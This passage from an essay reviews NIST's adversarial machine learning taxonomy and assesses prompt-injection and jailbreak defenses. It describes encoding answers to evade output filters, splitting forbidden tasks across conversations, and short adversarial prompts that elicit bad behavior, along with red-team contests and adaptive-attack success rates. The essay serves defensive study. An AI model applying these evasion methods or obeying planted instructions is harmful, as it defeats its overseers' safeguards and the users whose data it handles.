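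Another way is to give the model access to untrusted sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface. Instead of a whole email, the model with permission to act might receive the date and one of five categories. A planted instruction could then do no more harm through the interface than produce a wrong date or category. This makes the assistant less useful to Maria, who may want it to read a message and carry out the request in it. These designs also depend on someone deciding correctly which sources to trust and which actions to restrict.

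### Two theoretical limits

Vassilev and colleagues cite two results, one about the model and one about the filter, to show that better training and better filters may not eliminate prompt injection.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Let α be the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small but not zero. Now suppose the attacker writes sentences typical of the ill-behaved part. Each one is evidence about which part is "speaking", and it shifts the model's weights toward the ill-behaved part. Let β measure how different the two parts are, as the least average shift per sentence on a logarithmic scale. A prompt that brings the model's average behavior within ε of the bound on the ill-behaved part's behavior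 then exists, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

Because the formula depends on the logarithm of α, making the ill-behaved part much rarer adds little to the length of the prompt an attacker needs. With α = one in a billion, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4 sentences, so three are enough. If the developer makes the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer, the formula gives 3.1. A fixed safety prompt at the start also offers limited protection, since the attacker can overcome it with a prompt whose length grows in proportion to the safety prompt's. Choosing the best of n answers adds only log(n)/β sentences to what the attacker needs.

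Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, so as a stand-in they trained a copy to show a bad trait, such as a lack of agreeableness. They sampled sentences from the copy and fed them to the original, which began to behave like the copy after about three sentences. A standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The estimate of β was about five times larger after safety training than before it. This suggests that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but easier to single out, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

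The theorem requires more than the "any probability" of bad behavior that Vassilev and colleagues mention in their summary. The two parts must remain distinguishable as the text grows longer, and the ill-behaved part must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt. Real models may not divide so neatly. The theorem also assumes that the model's parameters are fixed, and it does not cover separate filters that block prompts or answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model, but if three sentences are enough to bring out bad behavior, a limit short enough to prevent it would be too short to be useful. The tests on Llama 2 are good evidence that the mechanism works for simple traits, but they do not show that a few sentences can bring out a rare and difficult skill.

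The other result, from *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), is about filters. It assumes that a model can encode its answer in any way the user asks and that the user can decode it. A forbidden answer is still forbidden when encoded, so a filter should block it too. But any harmless-looking text could stand for a forbidden one in some code, and a filter cannot rule this out if it has only the output and no information about which codes the user knows. To be sure of stopping every forbidden answer, it would have to block everything.

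The limits are looser in practice. The models of 2023 often made mistakes when encoding text, although Glukhov and colleagues expected tools that run code to fix this. A filter can also refuse anything that looks encrypted, if the developer accepts losing some legitimate uses. Most importantly, the proof does not apply to a filter that reads the user's request along with the answer, because the request may reveal how the answer was encoded. Glukhov and colleagues argue that such a filter faces a different obstacle, since no general method can determine what every possible program will do. They concede that this does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

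Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that no filter on single exchanges can reliably stop. The user splits a forbidden task into harmless parts, asks for each in a separate conversation, and puts the answers together. This works only if the user already knows how the parts fit together, and it achieves less when the user knows less. They conclude that filtering is a security problem and recommend access controls, which separate trusted users and sources from untrusted ones. The fallback in the 2025 edition is similar. Neither theorem counts against this fallback, because it limits what a subverted model can do.

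Vassilev and colleagues reply that testing before release is still useful despite the theorems. It can close off many routes and so make a successful attack take more resources than most attackers can or will commit. This is a fair answer to theorems that prove only that some successful attack exists. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because the 2025 edition itself describes attacks that work on many requests and carry over from one model to another. One skilled person can find such an attack and share it with everyone else. Vassilev and colleagues therefore add that organizations may need measures beyond testing if their models have dangerous capabilities or make high-stakes decisions.

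## How was the report received, and have later tests borne it out?

Most published reactions to NIST AI 100-2 summarized it without judging it, and much of the praise came from companies that sell security products.

The security press emphasized the lack of a complete defense. In January 2024, SecurityWeek's *NIST: No Silver Bullet Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* reported that no foolproof protection existed and repeated Vassilev's remark about snake oil. The article also swapped the definitions of the two basic categories, saying that predictive AI creates new content and generative AI forecasts from old data. In 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* also led with the limits of defenses, citing the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, the high cost of formal verification, and the lack of reliable benchmarks.

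Law firms wrote short notes on the report for clients. Baker Botts' *Adversarial Machine Learning; NIST Publishes Work Laying Out Types of Threats*, on the 2024 edition, called existing defenses "incomplete at best" and advised organizations to know this before they deploy AI. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* (National Law Review, 2025) covers the report's purpose, audience and types of attack in two paragraphs but does not mention that the defenses have limits.

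The strongest praise came from Joseph Thacker of AppOmni, which sells security for online business software. He told SecurityWeek that the 2024 edition was "the best AI security publication" he had seen. He liked its depth and its names for varieties of prompt injection, and said it was clear that defense is an unsolved problem. Another vendor, Adversa AI, called the 2025 edition "a major leap forward" in *NIST's New AML Taxonomy*. Its comparison of the two editions is unreliable, though, because it lists indirect prompt injection as new in 2025, when the 2024 edition already had a section on it.

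Anderson and Fordyce, who co-wrote the 2025 edition, promoted it on the blog of their employer, Cisco. They stressed the shared vocabulary and the new index, which makes it easier for other documents to cite an attack. They also wrote that the previous edition had "misuse violations" as a fourth goal, but it had "abuse", so they seem to have overlooked the change of category. Their post recommends "a real-time prompt injection detection solution", the kind of product that AI security companies sell.

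### Use in other documents

NIST wanted the taxonomy to inform later standards, but there is little sign so far that it has. In May 2026, the OECD's catalog of AI policies added the 2025 edition, with a fair summary that mentions the limits of the defenses. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new rules, wrongly lists both editions as adopted "cybersecurity regulation", although the report is voluntary. These entries show that officials know about the report, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used its terms in a standard.

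Two government bodies have written about prompt injection without using the taxonomy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, organizes his advice around a security standard from ETSI, a European standards body, and points to the OWASP list of risks. The other body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), is part of NIST. It prefers the term "agent hijacking" for an indirect prompt injection that takes over an agent. Neither its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* nor its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives a NISTAML number.

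The common use of the phrase "indirect prompt injection" is poor evidence of NIST's influence, because Greshake and others were using it in 2023, before either edition came out.

### An objection and some gaps

None of these readers disputed the classification or the conclusion about defenses. The closest to an objection came from David C, who did not mention NIST but calls it "dangerous" to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, as both editions do. His concern is that a web developer who takes the comparison at face value may look for an equally reliable fix, which doesn't exist.

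He prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Vassilev and colleagues use the comparison to explain where the weakness comes from, and their advice to plan for a model that attackers can subvert is close to his.

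The 2025 edition has more obvious gaps. Vassilev and colleagues do not rank the defenses and seldom give success rates, so a company choosing between a detection model and an instruction hierarchy learns that neither is complete, but not which fails more often. Most of the evidence also dates from 2024 or earlier.

The report's stated aims partly explain these omissions. Vassilev and colleagues offer the taxonomy as a starting point rather than an exhaustive survey, and leave the acceptable level of risk to each organization, which excuses a missing attack or threshold. The aims are a weaker excuse for the missing rates, because Vassilev and colleagues also want to help organizations make their defenses more effective, and an organization needs some idea of how well each defense works to do that.

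Because of where Anderson and Fordyce work, readers have reason to look for bias toward security products in the 2025 edition, but it shows no obvious sign of any. The edition warns that attackers can fool detection models, and companies can follow its advice on system design without buying a filter.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) supplied many of the missing numbers by retesting twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, included Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped break the image defenses years earlier. Developers of language model defenses had mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, or generic attack programs with little computing power, and most had reported that almost no attacks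 succeeded. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks throughout. They ran automated methods that used the results of each attempt to improve the attack, and held a contest with more than 500 participants.

| Kind of defense | Defense | Success rate of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Safety prompt tuned by computer | RPO | 98% |
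| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detection model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detection model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Second run to check the first | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Hidden test phrase | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every trial |

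The same defenses had looked excellent against the standard attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark for hijacked agents. As few as 1% of those attacks got past Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% got past MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the state of image defenses a decade ago, because researchers had learned to test with adaptive attacks and then stopped when they moved to language models. The results also better justify Vassilev and colleagues' decision to leave out success rates, since a ranking based on fixed attacks would have been very little help in choosing a defense.

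The team chose the twelve defenses for variety and tested them on different tasks, so the study does not give a failure rate for defenses in general. The conditions also favored the attackers. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which an outsider rarely can. In the StruQ test, the attack only had to make the model print a set phrase, not steal data. But the contestants had limited information and still succeeded in every case the team evaluated. On a selected subset, they together solved every scenario, while the automated search solved 69%.

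Nasr and colleagues say detectors are easy to deploy and block some careless attacks, but combining several of them did not stop adaptive attacks. A detection product is therefore not a complete solution, and David C likewise warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

The 2025 edition's phrase "do not offer full protection" now looks too mild for defenses that rely on prompt wording or on training against a fixed set of attacks.

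### Attacks on agents

NIST had evidence suggesting this before the 2025 edition came out. In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in a simulated office. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used in development. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.

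CAISI also measured five hijacking tasks separately, from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% after 25 tries. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80% because some hijacks rarely worked however often the testers repeated them. An average success rate can therefore hide both a dangerous task that nearly always works and one that nearly always fails.

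Two public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, involved many more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which collected 1.8 million attacks on agents that ran on 22 models. The contest took place in March and April 2025 with nearly 2,000 participants, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, and more than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded, or about 3.4%.

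The later contest covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Its co-authors include Hamin and Davies, who worked on NIST's 2025 edition, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest. The attacks were adaptive, since people could see an agent's response and try again. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it.

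All 13 models failed at least once, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI noted that attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. A buyer's choice of model therefore matters, which the 2025 edition's general verdict on "current models" leaves out.

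Even a 0.5% success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so the contestants were not running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks with a single exchange, because contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. I expect real attackers to know less. But the rates include beginners' failed attempts and exclude hijacks the user would have noticed, so a skilled attacker who doesn't care about being noticed could succeed more often.

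### What the developers report

The companies' own figures show large improvements. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report it published with the model in May 2026, covers an agent that operates a web browser. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of individual attempts to hijack the agent succeeded without extra safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. With the safeguards on and the model's step-by-step reasoning off, no attempt succeeded in any of 129 test environments. Without safeguards, 50.7% of attempts had succeeded against an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6.

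Results vary with the setting as well as the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical environment, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.5% for Opus 4.8, which is a rate per attempt. Anthropic's evaluations have used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns how to attack, so the tests go beyond lists of known attacks.

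OpenAI has moved in the same direction. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one part of the product. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found few failures in GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly from the user and more when they came through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reported that resistance to indirect injection had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell about eighteenfold. Resistance reached 99.99% against users who try to override the developer's instructions.

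These numbers are impressive, but the attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI also trained the model to resist that kind of attacker. This training is much closer to the adversarial training that has lasted for images than to training on a fixed list of attacks, so the improvement is probably real, though it may be smaller against a person with a different style of attack. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warned developers against treating the automated attacks in their paper as a target.

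OpenAI's jailbreak tests deal with this problem better. Half the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and another test used attackers that adapted over several turns and differed considerably from the training ones. Astra also did better than earlier models on these tests, and it was tested without the separate filters that protect the finished product.

Google's experience shows why outside tests are useful. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that constant automated attacks during development had significantly improved Gemini's resistance to indirect injection, and it called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family so far. IT Brief New Zealand, covering the same research, reported that simple defenses worked well against basic attacks that did not adapt. But in Gray Swan's later contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of the 13 models to hijack.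 The two results are compatible because Google was comparing the model with its own predecessors.

None of the three companies' figures shows that prompt injection is solved. When OpenAI strengthened its browser agent in December 2025, it warned that such attacks were unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

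### Protection that does not depend on the model

Other researchers assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and try to limit the damage. One of the first major publications on this approach, as David C notes, was *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. It presents a system called CaMeL, which builds on Willison's idea of using two models with different permissions.

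In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot use tools, extracts the values the program needs from the untrusted material. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against rules set in advance. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's message. A stranger's email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. If the stranger plants a false address, the software still has a record that the address came from an untrusted source and can block the report from being sent there.

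CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. If the software and the rules are correct, the guarantee also covers attacks the testers didn't try, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing by finding better wording. CaMeL is therefore more like a certified defense than like the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, and it is the best support so far for the 2025 edition's advice to design around the model.

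This approach has drawbacks beyond the seven percentage points. Someone has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, Maria will get so many requests for approval that she stops reading them. As with Willison's design, a stranger's message can still distort the summary of her inbox.

David C recommends a simpler rule that needs no special software: while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to Maria's files and outgoing mail until it had finished. This would prevent many of the worst outcomes, but it would also rule out much of what people want an email assistant to do. He says a language model may not be a good choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.
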